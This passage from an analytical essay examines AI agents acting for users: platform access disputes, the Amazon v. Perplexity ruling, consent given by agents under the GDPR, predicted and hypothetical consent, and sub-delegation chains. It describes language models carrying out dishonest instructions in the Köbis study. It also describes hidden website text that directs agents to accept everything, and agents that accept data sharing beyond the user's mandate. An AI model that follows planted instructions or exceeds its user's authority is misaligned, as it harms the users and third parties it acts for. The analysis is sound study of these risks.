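Platforms object that they own their servers and need not help competitors, and American antitrust law largely supports them. Pattison and colleagues accept that this is the law but want legislators to change it. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a user and a website. They add that platforms call themselves open and neutral marketplaces when faced with liability for their users' conduct, and argue that this neutrality should also limit platforms' control over how people reach them. The comparison with screen readers is convincing for an agent that reads listings to Ana, but less so for one that writes to a hundred landlords, because its messages create work for other people and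 a screen reader does not.

Agents also do not look at advertisements, which pay for many free services. Pattison and colleagues argue that since users may lawfully block advertisements, lost advertising may not justify blocking agents. This is one of their weaker replies, because the right to block advertisements does not include a right to be served without them, and many news sites turn away readers who use ad blockers.

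Pattison and colleagues do allow restrictions that address a concrete risk. A restriction must serve its stated aim, no milder measure can be enough to achieve that aim, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits. A limit on how many pages an agent can load in an hour could pass this test, while a ban meant to protect the portal's own agent from competition would fail. They also accept that some online spaces may keep agents out. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia banned it after volunteer reviewers flagged it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles. They insist on a concrete justification each time, because the exception could grow large if every platform whose users would rather deal with people claimed it.

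### Delegation rights

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define the entitlement more tightly. In their account a delegation right is an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has, and it has four features:

- It is revocable, so Ana can end the agent's access.
- It preserves identity, so the agent acts as Ana's representative and does not become a new account holder.
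- It is limited in scope, so the agent may do nothing that Ana's own account does not permit.
- It is specific to a mode of use, so it affects how Ana exercises her privileges and not which ones she has.

The last feature shows that Ana and the platform are disputing who decides whether she must view the listings by hand, not whether she has a right to see them. Zhang and Xu treat this as a problem of control and compare three solutions in an economic model. If the platform decides, Ana and the agent's provider invest less time and money, because the platform can block the agent once they have adapted it to the site. If Ana decides, they invest more, but the provider has too little reason to prevent harms to the platform or third parties. Under the third solution, "certified delegation", an agent that meets checkable standards for matters such as authorization, security and data use gets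 protected access, and the platform may refuse any other agent.

In the simulations, certification wastes less value than either alternative. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate any real dispute. The result also depends on someone writing a sensible standard and checking compliance honestly. If certification were expensive, it could keep out small providers that posed no danger.

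Under both proposals, an agent may never do more than its user may do. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves, but the platform must then justify a restriction, whereas Zhang and Xu require the agent to qualify for protection first. Neither approach lets the user's permission replace everyone else's, so even a certified agent needs Emil's consent before it uploads his bank statements to the portal.

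### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American court case has tested whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent to use a company's website. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it did not authorize this, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

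On 9 March 2026 the trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court thought Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the AI agent's access, whether or not its customers had. Ballard Spahr (2026) adds that stays during the appeal kept the injunction from taking effect.

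The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated it on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant is a tool. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon argued that these instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's, while Perplexity likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The court sided with Perplexity because only the user's computer communicated with Amazon, which meant that the user had accessed the site.

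The holding is narrow. Ropes & Gray quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The holding covers only the two anti-hacking statutes, so Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. It concerns Amazon's chances of success and is not a final judgment. It also depends on how the Assistant works, so the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contacted Amazon directly.

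In August, Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, reported that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then amended its complaint in the trial court to allege that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeal judges. On 1 December Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported that the trial judge had dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

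Pattison and colleagues completed their paper on 16 July, before the Ninth Circuit's reversal. It describes an emerging rule that an agent needs authorization from both the user and the platform. The reversal undercuts that rule as a reading of the anti-hacking statutes, and the court's view of the Assistant as the user's tool resembles the paper's comparison with a browser. But the decision does not establish the delegation principle, because the court decided who had entered the site and did not say that Amazon must let agents in. Constantin reports that Amazon has since blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

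The ruling may also disadvantage users. If Ana is the one who enters a site when her agent does, she may also be the one who breaks its terms. A provider that knows a site forbids agents should tell her before she sends one there.

### Wrongs that nobody can order

Suppose Ana earns £28,000 and tells her agent to write £35,000 on a rental application. She has no right to deceive the landlord, so she cannot give the agent that right. Her instruction does mean she cannot complain afterwards that the agent lied in her name, but the landlord still can. Pattison and colleagues include the same limit in their account of access, under which a platform may block an agent's conduct if that conduct would be unlawful for the principal.

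Ana cannot authorize her agent to do what she may not do herself, so people who disagree about what she may do will also disagree about what her agent may do. Most people think a tenant may keep her maximum rent secret, and her agent may do so too. It is more doubtful whether she may invent a rival offer to hurry a landlord, but anyone who thinks this is wrong for Ana should think it is wrong for software acting on her instructions.

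People usually state a goal and let the agent find a way to reach it, rather than give an order as blunt as "lie about my income", and this seems to make dishonesty easier. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people had to report the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

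About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote rules for a machine to report them. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they instructed the machine by turning a dial towards profit. To cheat by writing a rule, a person has to spell out the lie ("if it shows a two, report a six"), but they can turn a dial without putting the lie into words.

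In further experiments, people gave written instructions to either human agents or language models. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings to the models' instructions made them comply less often but usually did not stop them completely, and specific prohibitions worked better than general appeals to ethics. The models tested are now old, so current ones may comply more or less often. The finding about dials and rules depends less on the models, because it concerns what people choose to ask for.

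A vague goal cannot authorize the wrong that follows from it, since even an explicit order could not. But the principal can still be responsible for that wrong. In the die-roll task, the machine could increase profit only by misreporting, so someone who understood the task and turned the dial all the way toward profit was in effect asking it to lie. "Get us the flat" is different, because an agent can pursue that goal honestly. If Ana has no reason to expect a false statement about her salary, she is hardly to blame for the first one, and the provider is more responsible. She shares the blame if she notices it and tells the agent to carry on in the same way.

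A principal who suspects that the agent is lying and prefers not to look falls between these cases. She can truthfully say that she never told it to lie. But the landlord loses just as much, and she is at least reckless because she could have prevented that loss by adding "say nothing false about our income" to her instructions.

### Voting, marriage and medical refusal

A person may have to make some decisions herself, even when they are entirely her own and wrong nobody else. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults appoint an attorney to decide for them if they later lose mental capacity. But nobody can use the Act to agree to a marriage on another person's behalf or to decide how that person votes. An attorney can refuse medical treatment for someone, but only once that person is unable to decide for herself.

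British voters can already appoint a proxy to vote for them, for instance when they are away on polling day. The proxy is supposed to vote as instructed, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can check. A defender of AI voting might say that Ana has no time to read five manifestos, that her agent could compare them with what it knows of her views, and that some people already copy a newspaper's recommendations.

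The case against delegating a vote rests partly on other people's interests. A vote is a small share of power over everyone else, which helps to explain why Ana may not sell hers, even to a willing buyer. If one company's model decided how millions of people voted, its training could sway an election without any voter intending it. The model's advice could have a similar effect if people simply followed it. Ana would then hold what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, while the agent held the real authority. Requiring her to mark the ballot herself therefore protects less than one might hope, but it gives every voter a chance to disagree with the agent, which seems a good enough reason to keep the rule.

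A few places allow marriage by proxy, in which a stand-in speaks the vows for someone who is absent. Montana allows it for members of the armed forces, among others. The stand-in only delivers the absent person's decision to marry a particular person. An agent with the power to choose the spouse would be making the decision itself, even if it kept within limits on age, religion and location.

Someone who trusts her agent's judgement more than her own might find it paternalistic to bar the agent from making the final choice of a partner. Many people are happy with partners their parents or matchmakers found for them, but in arrangements that most people regard as free, the couple can still refuse after they have met. The partner also has an interest in the rule, because he presumably hopes that she will choose him herself, and an agent's choice within agreed limits doesn't give him that. A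 landlord has no similar interest in whether Ana chose his flat herself, because he wants the rent, and a lease signed within her limits secures it.

Medical refusal is the hardest of the three, because an unconscious patient would have no say at all if nobody else could decide for them. The Act lets surrogates decide, with safeguards. An attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing him expressly says so, and he must be a human adult, so an AI agent cannot hold the role.

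There is a case for letting the patient hand over the choice while she can still decide. Some patients find medical decisions unbearable and tell the doctor or a husband to choose, and forcing a frightened person to weigh survival rates does little to respect her. A general instruction to an AI agent is much harder to defend, because she may feel differently about a ventilator once she needs one, a mistaken refusal could kill her, and somebody can ask her in less than a minute.

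Once a patient can no longer answer, an agent that knew her well might still help her surrogate by predicting what she would have wanted. Renzo's perfect mind-reader had to wait for people to decide, because a prediction of their choice was not yet a decision. That objection has less force when the patient will never decide again, because nobody can obtain her consent and a good prediction may be the best guide her surrogate has.

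## When an agent agrees on someone's behalf

While Ana is at work on Tuesday, her agent opens a letting portal and finds a banner with a request to accept the terms of use and let the portal share her browsing history with 140 advertising companies. The agent presses "accept all" and keeps searching. The portal's records show that someone using Ana's account agreed at 11:20, but Ana knows nothing about it. She may have consented when she instructed the agent on Sunday, when it clicked on Tuesday, or not at all.

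An agent's click on "I agree" counts as consent only if it expresses something the person decided. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality under European law. Its click is a technical means of expressing a person's will and, apparent authority aside, binds that person only within the powers they gave the agent. On Sunday Ana wrote, "Find us a flat near the station for under £2,400." Her instruction plausibly covered accepting ordinary terms of use, since that is part of looking at listings, but not sharing her browsing history with advertisers, which doesn't help find a flat. The same click can therefore express her consent to the terms without expressing consent to the data sharing.

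### The GDPR's four requirements

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept its definition of consent after leaving the EU. When a company relies on consent to use personal data, or needs it to place cookies, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous (LexBlog, *EDPB updates consent guidance to clarify its position on consent*, 2020). All four requirements are harder to meet when software agrees on a person's behalf.

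Consent is not freely given if a website makes entry conditional on accepting non-essential cookies. This is the position of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, according to Global Compliance News' *EU EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020). If the portal hides its listings until visitors accept advertising cookies, the agent's consent is invalid, as Ana's own would be. Agents may accept such conditions more readily than people do, because clicking "accept all" is often the quickest way to finish the task. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent could consent for its user in exchange for access to a service, by mistake or because of an attack.

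Specific consent covers a stated purpose, and "find us a flat" states Ana's purpose but not the advertisers'. The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, lists the related risk that organizations will define the purposes of an agent's data processing too broadly so that the agent can handle open-ended tasks.

When an agent consents for Ana, she has to be informed herself, even if the agent has read the privacy policy. As with any delegation, she has to know the limits on what it may accept, which here means which kinds of data it may release, to which kinds of company, and for what purpose. The agent can read a whole policy in seconds, while two in five UK adults admitted in a survey that they never read cookie policies or settings. ICO's *Innovation opportunities* reports that figure and expresses interest in agents that compare a site's policies with their users' preferences. It is uncertain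 whether a court would accept Ana's knowledge of her agent's limits as informed consent under the GDPR.

Unambiguous consent requires a clear affirmative action. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not count, according to National Law Review's *EDPB issues updated consent guidelines while German Federal Supreme Court follows*, and the EDPB says the same of scrolling and swiping. In a 2026 joint opinion on browser settings that would answer cookie requests automatically, the EDPB and EDPS (the latter supervises the EU's own institutions) object to any standard that consents by default. An agent set to "accept all" by default has the same defect as a pre-ticked box, because its maker made the choice instead of the user.

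The AEPD holds that organizations should not let agents give consents automatically "without some kind of control". When an organization relies on people's consent, the AEPD suggests letting them set that consent separately for each category of data, use and recipient, with lists of what they allow and forbid, and change or withdraw it at any time. Its guidelines concern organizations and exclude domestic use, so they apply to Ana's private agent only by analogy. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report is explicitly not guidance. Neither the AEPD's guidelines nor the ICO's report settles what Ana's agent may accept for her.

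### Saying no is easier to delegate

Article 88b of the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, would make websites respect choices that people's software sends automatically. According to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, an article from the German outlet netzpolitik.org, these signals could come from a browser, an operating system or specialized programs called consent agents. Germany already regulates such services, but websites may ignore their signals, and the regulator had certified only one service by June 2026.

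The proposal may not survive. The member states moved to drop it on 18 June 2026, reportedly because they feared that news media would lose advertising income (Kollnig, 2026, *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*). Nineteen groups want it restored, with signals that bind each company separately for each purpose (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*). Such signals would partly meet the requirement that consent be specific. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Members of the European Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments, and the lead negotiators hope for committee votes before February 2027 (Lider, *Kraj cookie bannera?*).

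American experience is mostly with automatic refusals. Kollnig describes the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that has let people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data since 2020. Twelve US states now require companies to honour it.

Refusing on someone's behalf needs less authority than accepting. If the agent wrongly declines the advertisers' request, Ana's rights are unchanged and she can still accept later, but if it wrongly accepts, 140 companies get her browsing history, and withdrawing consent won't erase what they have learned from it. An agent without instructions should therefore decline requests that the task doesn't require. This doesn't apply to every request. For example, if a landlord asks for a credit check by five o'clock and the agent refuses without telling Ana, she may lose the flat.

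### Four possible grounds for a yes

Suppose a landlord wants to pass Ana's payslips to a referencing company, which checks whether tenants can afford the rent. Her AI agent might agree on any of four grounds.

| Ground | The fact behind the agent's yes | Has Ana decided anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Express mandate | Ana said beforehand that the agent may share her payslips with referencing companies | Yes |
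| Tacit consent | Ana has seen the agent share them before and has kept using it | Perhaps |
| Predicted consent | The agent is 97% confident that Ana would say yes | No |
| Hypothetical consent | Ana would say yes if she were rational and well informed | No |

An express mandate is the safest basis for consent, since Ana has made the decision and the agent only applies it. Rida recommends that people set tighter limits as agents become more autonomous. An agent that fills a shopping basket can wait for the person's approval, while one that compares, books and pays across several services needs budgets, lists of approved services and an off switch. Under the EU's revised rules on digital identity, a person's electronic wallet could also hold a certificate that shops could check, stating, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 on her behalf. A similar certificate for Ana might name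 the documents the agent may share. It would prove to the landlord that she had authorised the agent to share them, but not that she had understood what she was authorising.

As Rida points out, mistake, fraud and duress can still undo consent given through an agent, but they may take new forms. A landlord's website could contain text, invisible to people, that instructs visiting agents to accept everything. The landlord would then have obtained Ana's apparent agreement by a trick, even though nobody lied to her in person, and he could not rely on it any more than if he had tricked her directly.

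### Tacit consent

A person gives tacit consent through conduct, without saying so. John Locke used the idea to explain why people who never swore allegiance to a government must still obey its laws. In his view, anyone who enjoys the benefits of a territory consents to its government, even a traveller who only uses the highway.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected in the 1960s that Locke's account makes consent meaningless. As Singh summarizes her argument, Locke holds that a person is subject to the laws only if she consents, but then counts merely living in the country as consent. People are governed in exactly the same way whether or not they consent. Pitkin concluded that what matters is whether the government deserves consent, and that people have a duty to resist a tyrannical one.

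A provider could argue, as Locke did about governments, that Ana has tacitly consented, because she has used the agent for three weeks and has not complained about it sharing her payslips with four companies. But her silence can count as consent only if she knew about the sharing and could easily have stopped it. If the provider treats ignoring a notification, opening the app and looking at a flat each as agreement, almost nothing she does counts as refusing, so her "agreement" is no evidence of what she wants.

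Tacit consent can be real when those conditions are met. Suppose the agent tells Ana each evening which documents it sent and to whom, and includes a button that stops further sharing. She reads the message, replies "great, any viewings tomorrow?" and leaves the button alone. Most people would think she had accepted the practice, much as a customer accepts a barber's usual cut by sitting still. The GDPR is stricter and requires a clear affirmative action, which is sensible for companies that deal with millions of strangers and profit from treating silence as a yes. Ana's tacit consent covers only later sharing, so the agent needed some other basis for sending the first payslip.

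### Predicted consent

An agent that has read years of Ana's email may be able to guess her answer. Suppose it knows that she has sent payslips to three referencing companies before, and estimates a 97% chance that she would do so again. This is an estimate of what she would do if the agent asked, whereas the probability in the delegation envelope concerned whether she had already authorized an act. Even if the agent were 100% sure she would agree, she might not have authorized anything.

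Ana's past behaviour can also be a poor guide to what she wants. The ICO's research on cookies and website design found that people often end up with privacy settings other than the ones they would prefer, partly because companies design the choices to mislead them. An agent that learned from Ana's responses to her last 500 cookie banners might accurately predict that she would press "accept all" because it was the large green button. The agent would then repeat, much faster, a choice she never really wanted to make.

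Current predictions of individuals are also far from perfect. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 studies that compared people's answers with those of "digital twins", language models given detailed information about each person. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were models given only demographic facts. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. A model can score well by predicting what people like Ana usually say and still be wrong where Ana is unusual, which is where asking her matters most. If nine in ten tenants would accept a clause against pets, the agent may confidently accept it for Ana, who decided last week to get a dog and has told only Chloe.

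The agent can still save Ana work by using its predictions of what she would want to prepare questions for her, rather than answer them for her. It can drop flats she would clearly hate, draft the reply she would probably send, and put the doubtful requests at the top of her list.

### Hypothetical consent

Predicted consent depends on what Ana would decide as she is, and hypothetical consent on what she would decide if she were rational and knew all the relevant facts, so the two can differ. Suppose she refuses every credit check because a company once confused her with someone else. The agent predicts that she will refuse this one too, but she might agree if she knew how unlikely another mix-up was. An agent that relied on hypothetical consent could therefore overrule a refusal it had predicted and still claim that she consented.

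Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to hypothetical consent in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. In his example, he owns a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody could make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

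The painting example shows that an agreement someone would have made does not bind her. Dworkin allowed that better-informed hypothetical agreements can still help to show that a rule is fair. In his example, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another, who is winning, refuses. The winner would surely have agreed to abandon such hands if somebody had raised the matter before the game. He never promised to, but the fact that he would have agreed helps to show that the rule is fair and that he objects only because he is winning.

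The same kind of argument can apply to the flat search. Suppose the lease doesn't say who pays if the boiler fails. Tenants and landlords who didn't yet know whose boiler would break would probably agree that the landlord should pay for the boiler and the tenants for anything they damage themselves. That is a good reason for a mediator to settle the dispute that way. Fairness can help interpret or complete an agreement Ana has made, but the agent still needs her consent to sign a new lease containing that clause.

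A defender of hypothetical consent can point to emergencies, but the argument works there only because nobody can ask the patient. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger without asking, and the natural explanation is that the patient would agree. If he were awake, the surgeon would have to ask him, even if any rational person would say yes. Ana may take until lunchtime to answer a message, but she can answer, so the emergency case doesn't justify agreeing on her behalf without asking.

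### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Medicine has long relied on surrogates, usually relatives, to decide for patients who cannot. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen; under the best-interests standard, what would be best for the patient. American practice generally prefers substituted judgment when the surrogate knows enough about the patient. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales uses best interests, but requires decision-makers to consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values. Substituted judgment resembles predicted consent. The best-interests standard is closer to hypothetical consent, because both can differ from what the person would actually say.

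Substituted judgment depends on surrogates knowing what patients want, but they often do not. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described medical situations, asked patients which treatments they would want, and asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes. The situations were hypothetical because patients had to be able to answer for themselves, so surrogates' accuracy might differ in real ones.

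Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that assuming each older patient wanted what most older patients wanted was about as accurate as asking the surrogates whom patients had chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and perhaps on her past medical choices.

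Supporters argue that a predictor could be more accurate than relatives and spare them some of the distress of guessing. Nathaniel Sharadin objects that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of evidence about this patient, just as they would be poor grounds for a criminal conviction. Relatives also rely on generalizations, though, as when a son reasons that his mother would refuse a feeding tube because most of her friends would. The personalized version answers the objection better because it draws on the patient's own words, but those words may not reflect her current values. Someone who joked at thirty that she would rather die than need a wheelchair may feel differently at seventy, and a language model can turn the joke into a fluent and convincing statement of her values.

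A predictor that guessed patients' wishes correctly ten percentage points more often than surrogates do would be useful for advice, but accuracy alone would not give it the authority to decide. A hospital would not let a nurse decide in place of a patient's wife just because the nurse could guess his wishes more accurately. Some patients also want their family to decide, even though they know the family may guess wrong.

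Ana's agent has a much weaker case than a surrogate for acting on a prediction, because it can ask her.

### Whether perfect accuracy would be enough

Suppose Ana's agent always guesses her choices correctly. It accepts exactly the requests she would have accepted and takes the flat she would have picked. She gets what she wants without the effort of deciding. If consent mattered only as a way of finding out what people want, she would have no complaint.

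The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation even when it doesn't matter for sovereignty. A perfect predictor could serve Ana's commitments very well, but it would take the last word from her unless she had asked it to choose.

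Ana's having the last word may matter even if an agent can predict what she would say, because she may not have made up her mind yet. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) asked people the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and their answers matched only about 81% of the time. People partly make up their minds when somebody asks them. Ana might look at the lease, ring Dev, and discover that she would rather live alone. A perfect predictor would presumably foresee this too, but if it acted on its forecast, she would never have the conversation that would have led her to that view.

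Another answer is that if a correct prediction gave permission, anyone with a good enough model of Ana would have the power to spend her money and share her payslips, even if she had never dealt with them. The letting portal might well have such a model. She would be protected only as long as the portal's owners used it honestly, and she could not check whether they did.

Deciding for oneself matters much more for some decisions than for others. Few people would miss choosing their own cookie settings. Ana can tell the agent, "For cookies, do whatever you think I'd want, and show me a list on Sundays." That is an express mandate, and the agent now has her authority to act on its predictions because she has decided to rely on them. She could delegate the payslip requests in the same way, with more care about who receives the payslips.

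Ben has given no such instruction. The lease would make all four tenants jointly liable, so the landlord could demand the whole rent from any one of them. The agent is 99% confident from the group chat that Ben would accept this, and it may well be right, but it still has to ask him.

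## When agents delegate to other agents

An agent with Ana's permission to search and bargain might hand part of the work to another agent, which might hand part of its own work to a third. This is sub-delegation, in which an agent passes on part of its task and authority. Ana deals only with the first agent, so what the others are allowed to do in her name depends on what she told it.

Suppose a woman tells her AI agent: "Find us a flat near the station for under £2,400 a month. You can haggle, and landlords can check that I can pay, but the check mustn't show on my credit file because I'm applying for a car loan." Her agent hires a negotiating agent from another company and tells it only that the client will pay up to £2,400 and accepts credit checks. The negotiating agent promises a landlord a tenant whose checks are already done, and hires a credit-check agent to do them. That agent runs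 a full search, which lenders can see.

| Handover | What Ana authorized | What the receiving agent understood | Could she still withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her agent | Searching, haggling, and checks that leave no mark | All of it, since it has her message | Yes, by telling it to stop |
| Her agent to the negotiating agent | Haggling, though she never mentioned a second agent | A rent limit, and a client who accepts credit checks | Only if her agent passes the message on |
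| Negotiating agent to credit-check agent | A check that leaves no mark | An order for a credit check | Only before the search runs, and only if two agents relay the message |

Ana's agent carelessly shortened her message. The other two agents each did what the previous one had asked, but Ana now has a mark on her file that she had expressly ruled out.

### The rule against delegating further

Lawyers have long held that a delegate may not delegate further without permission, a rule often quoted in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*. In *John McCann & Co v Pow*, an English case from 1974, a man asked an estate agent to sell his flat, and the agent passed the details to a second firm without the owner's permission. When a buyer came through that firm, the Court of Appeal held that the estate agent had earned no commission. The court reasoned that an estate agent holds a position of discretion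 and trust and cannot hand it to someone else without permission.

The rule against sub-delegation has exceptions. The principal may explicitly allow it, or a court may infer permission from the custom of a trade or the nature of the job, as when a client asks a solicitor to pursue a debtor abroad. An agent may also pass on purely mechanical work, such as delivering a notice, and may sometimes bring in help in an unforeseen emergency.

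Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent who appoints a subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent owes duties to the principal too. In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner approved a subagent to sell a ship in Japan for at least $90,000. The subagent bought it himself at that price, resold it for $160,000, and had to give the owner the profit.

One reason for the rule is that the principal chose this delegate for his skill and honesty. Whether that reason applies to an AI agent depends on which agent it delegates to. If Ana's agent starts a second copy of itself to read listings faster, she is still relying on the provider she picked. If it delegates to another company's agent, she is relying on a model, a vendor and terms that she never chose.

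The rule also protects the principal's secrets and gives her someone to hold to account. Both reasons seem stronger for AI agents, since software can copy her payslips to a dozen companies in a second and cannot pay damages. The emergency exception is weaker, because Ana's agent can usually message her and get an answer the same day, while a ship's agent in nineteenth-century Japan might wait weeks for a letter from the owner.

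The exception for mechanical work needs adjusting for software agents. Running a credit check takes no judgement, so a human agent could perhaps pass it to a clerk, but it exposes Ana's finances and may leave a mark on her credit record. A better test for software is what the second agent would receive and what it could change. Looking up the walking time to the station easily passes this test if the request contains only two addresses.

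### Consent chain degradation

What happened to Ana's instruction is an example of consent chain degradation, Haklidir's (2026) term for the progressive loss of specificity, validity and fit with context as consent passes from one agent to the next. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* is about robots. In one scenario, a resident tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot, which has a third throw out expired food. Each robot may interpret its instructions reasonably, but few people would say that tidying includes disposing of their property.

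Haklidir writes the process as

C_i = f_i(C_{i−1}, δ_i, ε_i)

where C_i is the consent as it stands after handover i, and f_i is the way the agent at that step passes it on. The term δ_i is the drift, meaning the gap between what the delegating agent intended and how the receiving agent interprets it. The term ε_i covers changes in circumstances since the person consented. In the flat search, drift turns "checks that leave no mark" into "checks". Circumstances would change if Ana lost her job on Tuesday while the negotiating agent was still offering landlords £2,400.

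This equation is only notation. Haklidir says that nobody can compute the function directly, and the equation gives no unit for drift or way to measure it. But an invented example can show why the length of a chain matters. If each handover has an independent 0.95 probability of preserving Ana's terms, they survive three handovers with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, and five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Real handovers are unlikely to be independent, because agents built on the same model may misread the same phrase in the same way. A chain that forwards Ana's original message at every step should lose much less than one that forwards summaries.

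Haklidir separately proposes a risk score, a weighted sum of four numbers between 0 and 1 that represent how irreversible the act is, how much time has passed, how long the chain is, and how ambiguous the original consent was. In the worked example, a patient has agreed to "daily care", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give her medicine. The four numbers are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the others, the score is 0.495, which exceeds the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the system asks her again. Swapping the weights on irreversibility and ambiguity lowers the score to 0.435, and the system would not ask. Haklidir acknowledges that the weights still need empirical work. Until someone does it, the score can help designers discuss risk but cannot show whether the patient still consents.

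The word "degradation" can also mislead, because the other agents' information about Ana's consent deteriorated, but the consent itself did not change. She still permits only checks that leave no mark. On Dougherty's view, the full search plausibly fell outside her consent, because a proper enquiry would have included looking at her own words.

### How limits pass down a chain

Engineers can at least stop authority from growing as it passes from agent to agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) sets out the types of AI-agent delegation that an access-control system, the software that controls who may open or change what, should be able to express.

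| Type | What it allows | In the flat search |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Whatever the principal may do | The agent uses Ana's email and documents as freely as she does |
| Scoped | Some actions or resources only | It may read her payslips but not her bank statements |
| Conditional | Action only while a condition holds | It may send payslips until 30 June |
| Depth-bounded | At most K onward handovers | With K = 1, it may hire the negotiating agent, which may hire nobody |
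| Group | Action only with approval from several principals | Three of the four flatmates must approve before it books a viewing |

Designers can combine these types, for example by giving an agent access to some documents for one week. Haklidir's framework forbids onward delegation unless the person has explicitly allowed it, much like the old legal rule. A depth limit of 1 would have kept the credit-check agent out of Ana's chain.

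Under attenuation, each agent can pass on only some or all of the authority it holds, and never more. If P₀ is the set of permissions Ana gives her agent, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets held further down, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

where ⊇ means "contains". If Ana never let her agent into her bank account, no later agent can get in through this chain. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, go further and want each agent to hand over only what the particular subtask needs. They suggest digital tokens to which every agent in a chain can add restrictions, so that a token for a whole folder might become one for reading a single document.

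Ibrahim and Li prove a related result, that an agent in their system gains access to a document only if three conditions hold at that moment: some human has permission to open the document, an unbroken series of valid delegations connects that human to the agent, and the agent is working in a part of the system to which the document belongs. So if hidden text on a landlord's website tricked the negotiating agent into trying to open Ana's bank statements, the attempt would fail. The proof assumes that every attempt passes through the system's checks. In a test with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under seven milliseconds, although the slowest took much longer. The tests used artificial data and measured speed and memory, so they do not show whether agents did what users meant.

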